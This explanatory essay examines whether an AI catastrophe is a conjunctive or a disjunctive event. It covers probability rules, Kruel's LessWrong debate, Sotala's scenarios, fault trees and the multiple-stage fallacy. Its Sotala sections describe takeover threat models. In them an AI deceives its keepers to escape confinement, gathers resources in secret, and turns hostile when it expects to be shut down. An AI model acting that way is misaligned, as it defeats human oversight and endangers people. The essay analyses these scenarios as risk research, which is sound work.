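# Is AI catastrophe a conjunctive or a disjunctive event?

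## XiXiDu's question and the logic behind it

A conjunctive event happens only if several conditions all hold, while a disjunctive event happens if at least one of several conditions holds. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence have argued since at least 2011 over which of the two an AI catastrophe would be. The choice affects probability estimates, because multiplying the probabilities of required steps tends to give a smaller number than adding up the probabilities of alternative routes.

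Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, posed the question in this form on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. His post of 14 November 2011 was titled *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that capability rises very fast. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. Kruel was criticizing the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that warned badly designed AI could cause human extinction. People around the institute often said that years of disjunctive reasoning supported this warning, meaning that many arguments led to it and it would stand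 even if all but one of them failed.

Kruel opened with two quotations. The first came from Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, who posted as lukeprog. A day earlier lukeprog (2011), in *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*, had announced that he and Anna Salamon would draft an academic overview in public, piece by piece. In the draft introduction Muehlhauser compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets, which can come about by many different paths and gather momentum once they start. He added, citing the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, that people tend to underestimate such "disjunctive" events. (In *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* the eyes and markets are still there, but the word has changed to "convergent".)

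The second quotation comes from an exchange between Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky wrote it on 24 June, months before the draft existed, though in Kruel's post it looks like a rejoinder to Muehlhauser. He was replying to Tallinn's objection to one of his own predictions. Karnofsky expected that any early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans do, would behave like Google Maps, working out a plan and reporting it but doing nothing more. Tallinn restated this as a chain of conditions: the first AGI would have to be of this kind, AND have no side effects, AND never serve to build an AGI of another kind. Tallinn gave the chain less than a 10% chance of holding on the "too many ANDs" heuristic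 alone.

Karnofsky replied that he and Tallinn surely agreed about the mathematics, but that nobody had well-defined probabilities to put into it, and that one can rephrase any prediction to sound like a product of endlessly many conditions. The scenario in which the institute's work proved useful looked like a long conjunction to him, while the Google Maps scenario looked like one to Tallinn. Kruel's quotation ends before the part about Tallinn's view. In the full passage, Karnofsky warns against counting ANDs on either side, which is about as much an objection to Kruel's own method as to Muehlhauser's.

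### The rules, and Mary in the supermarket

They agreed on the mathematics. The probability of a conjunction is P(A∧B) = P(A) × P(B|A), where P(B|A), the conditional probability of B, is its probability given that A is true. Each further condition multiplies the result by its own probability given all the earlier ones. The result can never exceed the probability of the least likely condition. The probability of a disjunction is P(A∨B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A∧B), where the subtraction removes the cases that the sum counts twice. It is always at least as high as the probability of the most likely condition. If the conditions are independent, the quickest way to calculate it is to multiply the probabilities that each one fails and subtract the product from 1.

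Kruel accepted disjunctive reasoning in itself. He agreed that AGI could be dangerous in many ways, but only under assumptions that he disputed. He illustrated the problem with the prediction that Mary is going to buy one of the thousands of products in the supermarket. This sounds safe as a disjunction, because she will buy something if she is hungry, if she is thirsty, or if she needs a new coffee machine. It sounds less safe as a conjunction, because she must have money, she must have some needs, and the supermarket must be open. Nothing stated so far even rules out that Mary is a dog. Kruel concluded that a prediction is at most as probable as its basic requirements.

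That follows directly from the conjunction rule. But the two framings of Mary's shopping trip are compatible. "She has some needs" summarizes the first list, so the full description is: Mary has money AND the shop is open AND (she is hungry OR she is thirsty OR she needs a coffee machine). Money and opening hours are shared premises, meaning that every listed route to the outcome depends on them.

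A hypothetical example shows how much a shared premise can matter. Suppose a catastrophe can come about by three routes, each with a probability of 10%. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Now suppose that all three depend on one premise with a probability of 20%, and that if the premise is true, each has an independent 50% chance. Each route still has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, so someone who assesses the routes one at a time will notice no difference, but the total falls to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5%. Ten such routes would bring the total to just under 20%, compared with 65.1% for ten independent routes, and no number of routes can raise it above 20%. Revising the premise's probability from 20% to 60% has a much larger effect, raising the total for the original three routes to 52.5%.

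Kruel's candidates for the shared premise were AGI and "explosive recursive self-improvement", in which an AI would rewrite itself to become much more capable. Their probability caps the probability of catastrophe only if every route to catastrophe requires them, and some writers describe routes that don't require explosive self-improvement.

One of the first objections under the 2011 post was that its title offers a false dichotomy. The commenter pointed out that any claim built from simpler true-or-false claims can be written both as an OR of ANDs and as an AND of ORs, which is a theorem of elementary logic. In the example above, if S is the shared premise and A, B and C are what each route also needs, then (S∧A) ∨ (S∧B) ∨ (S∧C) is equivalent to S ∧ (A∨B∨C), and both come to 17.5%. "Conjunctive" and "disjunctive" therefore describe how a claim is written, so Kruel's title question has no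 general answer.

His argument about Mary still holds despite the objection, because the rewriting doesn't change the cap and even helps to find it. Another commenter suggested putting the case for AI risk into "conjunctive normal form", an AND of ORs, to see how conjunctive it is. Any claim that then stands alone outside the brackets is a shared premise, and a critic who wants to lower the total should start there.

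### Unpacking the terms

Kruel's next step is weaker. He argued that "artificial general intelligence" and "explosive recursive self-improvement" seem simple only because ordinary language is vague. Defining them precisely requires further concepts, which need definitions of their own, and every statement in the finished definition must be true at the same time. He wrote the result as P(risks from AI) = P(P1∧P2∧P3∧P4∧P5∧P6∧…) and called the requirements "strongly conjunctive". He also added uncertainty about the methods people had used to arrive at the concepts.

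Spelling out what a claim already contains doesn't change its probability, though it can show that an earlier guess was too high. Making a vague claim more specific produces a different, less probable claim. If "recursive self-improvement" could happen in five distinct ways, each precise version is less likely than the vague original, which is true if any of the five is. Unpacking the claim therefore reveals alternatives as well as requirements, but Kruel listed only the requirements.

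He had not written down many of those either. A sympathetic commenter observed that he had shown AI risk *could* be unlikely, since self-improvement could be conjunctive, but had not said what the conjuncts were. The same commenter spent ten minutes on a list: self-improvement is useful to almost any system with goals; such systems can be improved a great deal; programmers are building them; and one of them may some day be powerful enough to get much of what it aims at. The commenter put each of the first three at 98% or more. If each figure already takes the earlier steps into account, the probability of all three is at least 94%, and nearly all the doubt is about the fourth. The first three conditions therefore barely lower the probability of the conclusion, which shows that the number of conditions is not informative without a probability for each.

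### Acting on arguments alone

Kruel had a second doubt, which would remain even if the probabilities came out high. He composed a mock creed in which believers must take over the universe to save it, build a self-improving AI that works out what humanity really wants, and meanwhile bargain with superintelligences elsewhere in the multiverse. To take this seriously, he said, one had to accept four things together: the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, belief in things that are implied by theory but cannot be observed, an unorthodox decision theory, and the intelligence explosion. A commenter called this unfair, because the institute's main thesis did not need the bargaining and rejecting the decision theory was no reason to reject the intelligence explosion. The objection is sound, since adding requirements lowers the probability of a conclusion only if the conclusion depends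 on them.

Kruel thought that sound arguments justify attention and further research, but not much else. If the whole case for global warming consisted of essays by someone who had never studied the climate, he wrote, he would not tell everyone to stop emitting carbon dioxide on that basis. If nobody had studied the safety of particle accelerators, he might read some convincing blog posts and give a 20% chance that a powerful accelerator would destroy the universe, a figure he believed to be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He connected this worry to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger promises or threatens something so vast that even a minute probability of it seems to outweigh every ordinary concern.

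Several commenters thought he had confused being unsure with being unable to say how unsure. One wrote that a probability is just a probability, so someone who gives recursive self-improvement 5% should say so and defend that number. Another said that a plan one finds 20% convincing is not a Pascal's mugging, and that weak evidence of a serious problem is a good reason to set up a research institute, which is roughly what had happened. Their logic was right, but the accelerator example raises a separate problem of judgment. An outsider can follow each step of an argument, find each plausible, and still produce a number that is wildly off. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, had voiced a related doubt when he joined Karnofsky's telephone call with Tallinn in May 2011. He thought it most likely that the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI would not apply to what actually happened.

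Kruel also noted that the size of a risk alone does not determine where effort should go. If one danger has a probability of 0.7 and people have a 0.0001 chance of solving it, while an equally bad danger has a probability of 0.1 and people have a 0.1 chance of solving it, work on the second averts more than a hundred times as much expected harm. This is relevant to deciding where to donate, but not to whether the catastrophe is conjunctive.

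### The list of 2012

In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* (2012) Kruel tried to supply the missing conjuncts. He gave five premises for an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM" in the forum's slang:

- P1: fast and dangerous self-improvement is logically possible. Returns to extra computing power might diminish steeply, he thought, and an AI might be unable to prove that its goals would survive its own rewriting.
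- P2: it is physically possible. The best theories of general intelligence were too abstract to tell.
- P3: it is economically feasible. Half a gram of antimatter would equal the Hiroshima bomb, but producing it would take two billion years.
- P4: it is the default outcome of creating AGI. Designers able to build such a machine would hardly forget, he argued, to limit the time, space and energy it may use.
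- P5: people develop AGI quickly. If they develop it slowly, they can learn from small mistakes.

He added a further requirement to each of two of these premises. One was that raw computation be enough to overpower humanity, and the other was that the AI be able to acquire resources. He imagined a hundred leading scientists and strategists sent back with machine guns to fight the Roman Empire. They would run out of ammunition, he argued, because knowledge is of little use without the industry behind it. A commenter replied by asking him to imagine 530 Spaniards, and later admitted that this was a cheap shot. Four more premises, P6 to P9, concerned the institute as a charity. They were that it could solve the problem of friendly AI, that it would not increase the risk or bring about something even worse, and that supporting it made sense at that time.

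This list is specific enough to test, and it held up poorly. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so P3 already implies P1 and P2. P4 is not necessary, since something can happen without being the default. P5 is not necessary either, since an explosion could come in a thousand years. P9 nearly restates the conclusion.

When premises overlap, multiplying their individual probabilities can give too low a result. If P1 has a probability of 90%, P2 of 70% and P3 of 40%, the product is about 25%. But if P1 and P2 hold whenever P3 does, the probability that all three hold is 40%. Gwern, a pseudonymous commenter, showed that splitting premises can also lower the result. If every premise is capped at 99% on grounds of general humility, a theory with two premises can reach 98%, but the same theory can reach only 94% if each premise is split into three equivalent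 ones that are also capped. Kruel's formula, P(P1∧P2∧P3∧P4∧P5), is correct and does not assume independence. The mistake was to treat every listed premise as a further reduction in probability. To correct this, another commenter suggested taking each premise's probability given the earlier ones and dropping any premise that the others imply.

Kruel conceded the double-counting and wrote "I am simply wrong". He had meant to show that the risk is less likely than its mere logical or physical possibility. This is true, and the conditional form of the rule expresses it without double-counting. In the same thread he called his opinion "highly volatile", saying that he had at times thought the institute was the best of all charities and had once felt sure that a technological singularity was coming. In a later post, *Breaking the vicious cycle*, he sought a truce with the institute, by then renamed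 MIRI. He apologised for giving offence, deleted some posts and offered to print MIRI's counterstatements above other posts. He did not say there that he had changed his mind about the argument.

### Whether evidence can bear on self-improvement

When Muehlhauser announced his overview, Kruel commented that the institute could hold its position for another thousand years because its concepts were too vague for new evidence to affect. Another commenter suggested a computer simulation of an intelligence explosion with simplified assumptions. A third replied that such a simulation would either rest on so many assumptions that it proved nothing or be as hard to create as the explosion itself.

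Evidence can still bear on the premise. Once AI does part of AI research, people can measure whether the research goes faster. A single speed-up would not establish an explosion, which requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Shrinking intervals between comparable improvements would count in favour of the premise, and lengthening ones would support Kruel's concern about diminishing returns.

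## The case that there are many routes to catastrophe

Kaj Sotala's 2016 series of blog posts, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, describes several routes to catastrophe. Some don't require an intelligence explosion, so Kruel's cap on the total doesn't apply to them. Sotala was answering critics who said that the usual story requires a series of events, in which the AI must escape from confinement, become powerful enough to take over the world, and do so before anyone notices. He later developed the posts into a book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018).

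In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala agreed that the critics "(correctly!)" objected to very specific scenarios with many burdensome details. Each detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. He rejected the inference that if one story is improbable, the whole case for AI risk fails. Someone securing a computer system doesn't stop after showing that one particular break-in is unlikely, and he wanted people to think about AI the same way.

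### Five ways the story can vary

Sotala varied the story along five dimensions, beginning with how much power the AI gains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a technological or other lead large enough for an AI to achieve complete world domination. Sotala thought a catastrophe could happen with less, since an AI might destroy most of humanity and itself in the same attack without ever dominating the world. He defined a *major strategic advantage* as a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one of serious damage to human well-being worldwide and ten million or more deaths.

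Lowering the threshold can only raise the probability, but it also changes the event. Ten million deaths would not be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Sotala connected the two through "global turbulence", a further step with its own probability: destruction on that scale could weaken institutions and long-term planning, and a later AI project might then go wrong with worse results.

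The next dimension is the point at which an AI stops cooperating with people. Sotala used a simple model by Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI turns hostile if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation).

P is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and EU, expected utility, measures how good it expects each outcome to be, judged by its own aims. Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60. It will attack only if it puts its chances above 60%. If it expects its developers to shut it down or a rival AI to strike first, cooperation may be worth only 5, and it will attack if it puts its chances above 5%. A fairly weak AI could therefore have reason to attack. Sotala added other influences, such as whether the AI can hide from retaliation and whether it values the people now alive. He listed irrationality as a factor that could make an attack either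 more or less likely.

Sotala then described several ways AI could reach a dangerous level of capability. One is an intelligence explosion. Another is a hardware overhang, in which computing power has advanced further than software, so the first program for general intelligence can immediately run in thousands or millions of copies. In a speed explosion, AIs design faster hardware and then use it to design the next generation sooner. Many AIs trading mainly with one another might also collectively outgrow the human economy. Sotala quoted an illustration by J. Storrs Hall in which such an economy grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years. Or power might shift to AIs gradually, as firms and governments automate one task after another to save money.

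Sotala's idea of "crucial capabilities" is the largest departure from the older story. An AI good enough at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or social manipulation could cause a catastrophe while being mediocre at everything else. How good it would have to be depends on the defences it faces, and human-level ability might be enough. Sotala noted that the Soviet Union could produce 90 to 100 tons of modified smallpox virus a year, and that the American and Russian nuclear arsenals could probably kill most of humanity. He attributed the absence of such a catastrophe to the values of the people in charge. His examples therefore also show that capability is not enough to cause a catastrophe, since governments have had it for decades.

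In a second post under the title *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala addressed the common reply that developers will keep a dangerous AI confined, describing several ways in which confinement could fail to help. The AI might escape by deceiving its keepers or exploiting a technical flaw. Its owners might release it for profit, out of mistaken confidence in its safety, because they think it deserves freedom, or in desperation if they are dying or losing a war. The chapter adds criminal and terrorist motives. Sotala noted that firms already trusted software with enormous sums, although a glitch had cost the trading company Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. Even a confined AI that only gave advice could end up in control if nobody dared to overrule it.

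The last dimension is the number of AIs. If there are many, confinement has to work for every one of them. But Sotala acknowledged that AIs with human values might help defend against the others.

### What the routes still have in common

Sotala combined these dimensions into four example scenarios. Two of them show how far apart the routes can be.

| | Classic takeover | Gradual takeover |
|---|---|---|
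| Strategic advantage | Decisive | Major |
| Capability at which AI turns hostile | High | High |
| Source of capability | Intelligence explosion | Gradual shift in power |
| Way of gaining autonomy | Escape | Release for economic reasons |
| Number of AIs | One | Many |

In the classic takeover, an AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers, improves itself, escapes to the internet, gathers resources in secret and strikes. In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand functions over to narrow AI systems until they can't do without the systems. Upgrades turn some of these systems into general intelligences, which gradually take over all the decisions. People know this is risky, but the arrangement is profitable and too much depends on it.

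The gradual takeover involves no intelligence explosion and no escape. If it can end in catastrophe, then not every route to catastrophe requires an explosion, and Kruel's five premises for an explosion limit only the probability of the routes that do. The same is true if an AI with a single crucial capability can cause a catastrophe. Sotala's answer to Kruel succeeds on this point.

But Sotala's account of the gradual takeover stops before anything terrible has happened. The AIs are running things and providing people with what they want, "for the while being", and he doesn't explain why this would end. Sotala wrote that most arguments for AI risk combine a capability claim, that AI could become able to do serious harm, with a value claim, that it might act on values that conflict with humanity's. He set aside a full analysis of the value claim and looked for alternatives only within the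 capability claim. His argument therefore has this structure: the AI's values conflict with ours AND (it gains power in this way OR that way OR another). A sceptic who gives the value claim a 5% probability can accept all his routes to power and still put the probability of a hostile takeover at no more than 5%.

Misuse could cause a catastrophe even if this premise is false. If a terrorist group uses an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, the harmful aims are the group's. With misuse included, the routes have little in common except a capable AI, harmful aims held by the AI or by someone who controls it, and defences that fail. People with harmful aims already exist, so a critic who wants to lower the total probability of catastrophe has to argue that AI is less likely to be capable enough or that the defences are more likely to hold.

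### AND and OR in one diagram

Real disasters can combine conjunctive and disjunctive structures, as a forum entry titled *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out. Engineers draw such combinations as fault trees, with the undesired "top event" at the top and each event's possible causes beneath it. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which one is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of fault trees to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

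Sotala's chapter builds on a fault tree by Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Six conditions stand near the top of their tree, and all must hold:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- people build an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
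- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Further down, the tree branches into alternatives. The starting AI could be a new design, an emulation of a whole human brain, or something else. The emulation branch is conjunctive, because somebody has to scan the brain, turn the scan into a digital model and run a simulation of it. Kruel's cap applies to the entire tree, however many branches the lower levels have, because the AND gate at the top requires self-improvement. Barrett and Baum deliberately limited their model to scenarios with self-improvement, and Sotala widened it.

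Choosing the right gate can be harder than listing the causes. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether safety measures built in before launch would be enough without further measures during the AI's self-improvement, so they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". If either set of measures would be enough, the AI's goals are unsafe only when both sets fail (AND). If both sets are necessary, one failure makes the goals unsafe (OR). If each set has an independent 30% chance of failing, the probability of unsafe goals is 9% with an AND gate and 51% with an OR gate. A lower gate in the same tree joins four measures. With the same independent 30% chance for each, the probability of failure at that gate is 0.8% with AND and 76% with OR. Barrett and Baum suggested assigning a probability to each reading of the gate, but they put no numbers into the model.

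Their text also shows how easy it is to confuse an *and* gate with an *or* gate. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's takeoff fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, and then restate this with an *and*. The *and* is correct, because they define containment as any measure that keeps the AI from a decisive advantage. A working measure of either kind would do that, so containment fails only if both kinds fail.

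### How people judge a list of routes

Muehlhauser's claim that people underestimate disjunctive events has experimental support. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a study in which Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. A simple event was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. A conjunctive event was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. A disjunctive event was drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, again putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the conjunctive bet to the simple one and the simple bet to the disjunctive one. The probability of winning was 48% for the conjunctive bet, 50% for the simple bet and 52% for the disjunctive bet, so most people chose the less likely event in both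 comparisons.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that people make this error because they start from the number they see, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little. They expected people to make the same error about complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can break down if any one of many essential parts fails. But the bets' chances of winning differ by only two percentage points, so people's choices are better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

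In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people underestimate causes left off a list, which is closer to Sotala's worry. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each branch would be the cause. With six named causes on the tree, people assigned 7.8% of failures to a seventh branch, "all other problems". Other groups saw trees with three of the named causes removed. The share of the missing causes should have moved to "all other problems", raising it to 46.8% in one version and 61.1% in the other, but people gave it only 14.0% and 22.7%. Car mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. Someone who knows only the classic takeover story will probably underestimate the likelihood of the other routes.

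The same experiments also support the opposite worry. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged that cause more important, although nothing about the car had changed. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a general account of this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated on average that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. Asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, they gave 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Splitting up unnatural causes in the same way raised the estimate from 32% to 53%. More than nine in ten American deaths were natural, so "unpacking" the categories made the estimate for natural causes more accurate but the one for unnatural causes less accurate.

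These findings are compatible. Bar-Hillel told people the contents of each bag, and they made their mistake when combining the draws. Tversky and Koehler's students had to estimate the probabilities of the parts themselves, and those estimates added up to more than their estimate for the whole. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have to both estimate the probability of each route and combine the estimates. They may overrate each route and then underrate the combination, and we can't tell from either experiment which error is larger.

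Even with no psychological bias, a long list can mislead if its author judges each route in isolation. The correct method is to estimate the probability of each route given that the earlier ones have failed to cause catastrophe. If three independent routes each have a probability of 30%, the total is 65.7%. But if the failure of one route suggests that AI is easier to control than people feared, the later routes become less likely. With 30% for the first, 15% for the second given that the first fails, and 8% for the third given that both fail, the total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.92, or about 45%.

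Some of Sotala's routes pass this test better than others. The gradual takeover does well, because without a sudden intelligence explosion, firms have more time to hand over control. Release out of mistaken confidence does less well if confinement has held, because developers careful enough to prevent an escape are also less likely to let the AI out by mistake.

A second objection is that listing alternative routes can produce too high a probability. This is the reverse of the "multiple-stage fallacy", the name that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that Kruel criticized, gave to reaching too low a probability by multiplying badly judged stages. Suppose ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a true probability of 1%, so the probability of at least one occurring is 9.6%. Someone who estimates each at 5% is off by only four percentage points per route, but gets a total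 of 40%. A writer can also make this error without any arithmetic, by calling the case disjunctive and leaving readers to imagine a large total.

The objection applies only if the individual estimates are too high, and Sotala gave no estimates. He wrote that each route would need its own assessment of plausibility. His list is therefore a good reason to distrust a low estimate based on a single scenario, but it doesn't support any particular high estimate.

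### Routes that interact

More recent work has made the routes more specific. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six of them step by step from hazard to harm, treating sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. In its biological-weapons pathway, people intend the harm and a capable AI helps them, so the AI needs no hostile aims. The paper also separates linear pathways from non-linear ones, in which the harm comes from how components interact, even though each may work as intended.

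Such interactions are hard to model. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which AI risk. General-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has listed, whereas reactor engineers could specify most failures in advance. The number of possible dependencies also grows quickly with the number of quantities. Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten form 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Bayesian networks represent conditional probabilities explicitly, but they can't show feedback loops without extensions. Sotala's hardware overhang, speed explosion and intelligence explosion form such a loop, since each can help bring about the others.

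*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes five overlapping families of bad outcomes: misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a geopolitical shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess". The author guesses that the hot mess is the most likely form if things go badly. In one version of it, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the American government to restrict new models, the United States and China develop AI in secret, and one side strikes first while it believes it is ahead. Only the strike would be a catastrophe by itself. Each detail makes this story less probable, and it has at least as many details as the classic takeover story. The hot mess category is more probable than this one story because it also includes many other combinations of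 events. The author still thinks a good outcome is more likely than not.

Sotala had argued that blocking one route is not enough. The essay adds that blocking one may make another more likely. If governments restrict the best models to themselves and a few trusted companies, terrorists will find it harder to misuse them, but the few who have access gain power over everyone else. Wide distribution has the opposite effects. So anyone who lowers the probability of misuse because of such restrictions must also raise the probability of concentrated power. The author expects technical work on controlling AI to help in most cases, because it makes loss of control less likely and would let legislators and journalists rely on AI when they oversee a government that uses it too.

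## The multiple-stage fallacy and its critics

Yudkowsky set out the multiple-stage fallacy in a 2016 Facebook post about stepwise estimates, which multiply the probability of each step given the earlier ones. His main example was "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of Yudkowsky's post on an explanatory website, lists the stages: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

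When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance. Silver's figures implied 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low probability might have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objected to the 25%. Even if the last two stages deserved 74%, the original 2% could still have been right if Trump's chance of passing all of the first four was about 2.7%, or about 41% for each. The comparison is also a little unfair to Silver, because market prices reflected Trump's margins and which rivals had dropped out, as well as the fact that he had passed four stages.

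Silver did not stick to his halving rule either. Morris (2016) reported in *Fortune* that Silver still gave Trump only 12 or 13% in early January, but at least four stages lay ahead, and four halvings give 6%. In a post-mortem published in May 2016, Silver admitted that the forecast had lacked a real statistical model and claimed that the starting probability should have been 10 to 12%. The election analyst Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed with the admission and discussed the claim. Six stages at 69% each give 11%, so underestimating every stage by 19 percentage points is enough to lower the result to 2%.

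### Three errors

For three steps, the conjunction rule becomes what is known as the chain rule:

P(A∧B∧C) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A∧B).

The chain rule of probability holds for any events, however strongly they depend on one another. Yudkowsky did not dispute the rule, but he identified three ways people put the wrong numbers into it.

The first error is to use P(C) where the rule requires P(C|A∧B). Someone estimating Trump's chance of accumulating delegates has to imagine a world in which he has already survived the scrutiny, done well in the early states and outlasted most of his rivals. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had imagined the Trump of August 2015 instead. Knowing the rule may not be enough to prevent this error, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when it happens.

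The second error is to treat a step as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Arbital's example is Silver's last stage, a convention fight that Trump avoided by collecting enough delegates beforehand. Suppose he had a 50% chance of winning a majority before the convention and, failing that, a 50% chance of winning a contested one. His chance of the nomination would then be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. A forecaster who treated both stages as necessary would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

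The third error is to give every stage a middling probability. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 90% and someone divides it into 24 stages. Giving each stage 95% sounds confident, but the product is only 29%. The stages would have to average 99.6%, and few people would be willing to give figures that high for all 24. Yudkowsky thought readers who have learned to fear overconfidence were most at risk of this error. The markets' 74% for Trump implied roughly 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and he thought those numbers would have sounded rash without a market behind them. Someone who is underconfident about each stage therefore becomes overconfident that the outcome won't happen. A motivated sceptic can lower the estimate further by listing more stages.

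A critic can check for the second error by naming another path to the outcome. The other two are mostly matters of judgment, because a figure of 50% doesn't show whether the forecaster imagined the earlier steps vividly enough or was too cautious to say 80%.

### A hidden factor

The cost of the first error can be very large when the steps share a cause. Imagine six steps that all depend on a hidden factor, such as how much voters really like a candidate. The factor is favourable or unfavourable with equal chance. If it is favourable, each step independently succeeds with a probability of 90%, and if it is unfavourable, with a probability of 10%. Each step taken alone has a probability of 50%, so the naive product is 1.6%. The true probability that all six succeed is

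0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%,

about 17 times as high.

The chain rule gives the same answer with the right inputs. The first step has a probability of 50%. Its success makes it 90% likely that the factor is favourable, which raises the probability of the second step to 82%. The third step has a probability of 89%, and the rest about 90%. Almost all the doubt comes from the first step, and a forecaster who enters 50% six times counts that doubt six times. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two steps is 81%, which is close to the markets' estimate for Trump, even though each stage on its own seemed to have a 50% chance.

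The same correlation makes people who add up alternatives overestimate the probability. If any one of the six steps would be enough, the naive calculation gives 1 − 0.5⁶ = 98.4%. The true figure is 73.4%, because an unfavourable factor tends to make all six fail together.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky criticized his second example more harshly, calling a page by the programmer Jeff Kaufman an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. To estimate the odds that cryonics would work, so that people frozen after death could one day be revived, Kaufman had listed some 30 things that might go wrong.

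In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman answered each point. His probabilities were already conditional, as he explained in a footnote. For instance, the figure for his cryonics organisation going out of business was the chance that it would fail given that society had not collapsed. He had left out alternative paths because he saw none that mattered. He put the chance of reviving the body itself, rather than scanning and emulating the brain, below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. He conceded part of the third point. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he had corrected in a later version. On motive, he said he had wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had set the probability at which he would sign up.

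Kaufman granted that it is hard to imagine several surprises in a row and account for them all. A commenter under a repost of Yudkowsky's essay showed how this might affect the cryonics estimate. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, a hidden factor that would also make somebody more likely to develop a way to revive people. Kaufman's total may therefore have been too low, but neither the commenter nor Yudkowsky worked out by how much.

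Other commenters objected to the name. "Multiple-stage fallacy" can mean that splitting an outcome into stages is a fallacy, or that people who do so often make certain mistakes. The first meaning lets a reader dismiss an estimate because it has stages, without finding a wrong number in it, and several commenters thought Yudkowsky had done this to Kaufman. Someone on LessWrong later coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the chain rule is false. They agreed that people treat optional stages as required and fail to condition properly, but complained that readers had remembered the name but not these mistakes. Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), acknowledges the worry and cites both Yudkowsky and Kaufman, but Nate Soares still accused it of the fallacy.

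A critic who accuses an estimate of the multiple-stage fallacy ought to offer a correction, such as raising one stage from 50% to 80%. The author can then argue about that stage, but has nothing to revise if the critic says only that there are too many stages.

### Whether splitting a question helps

One wrong forecast doesn't show a systematic bias. Events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty, and stepwise estimates that correctly dismissed a losing candidate get little attention. Kaufman similarly argued that two examples are too few, and he offered a counterexample. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each step, which he said works much better than guessing the total. But AI forecasters lack the records that let a business measure the conditional probabilities directly, by counting how many people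 who reached one step went on to the next.

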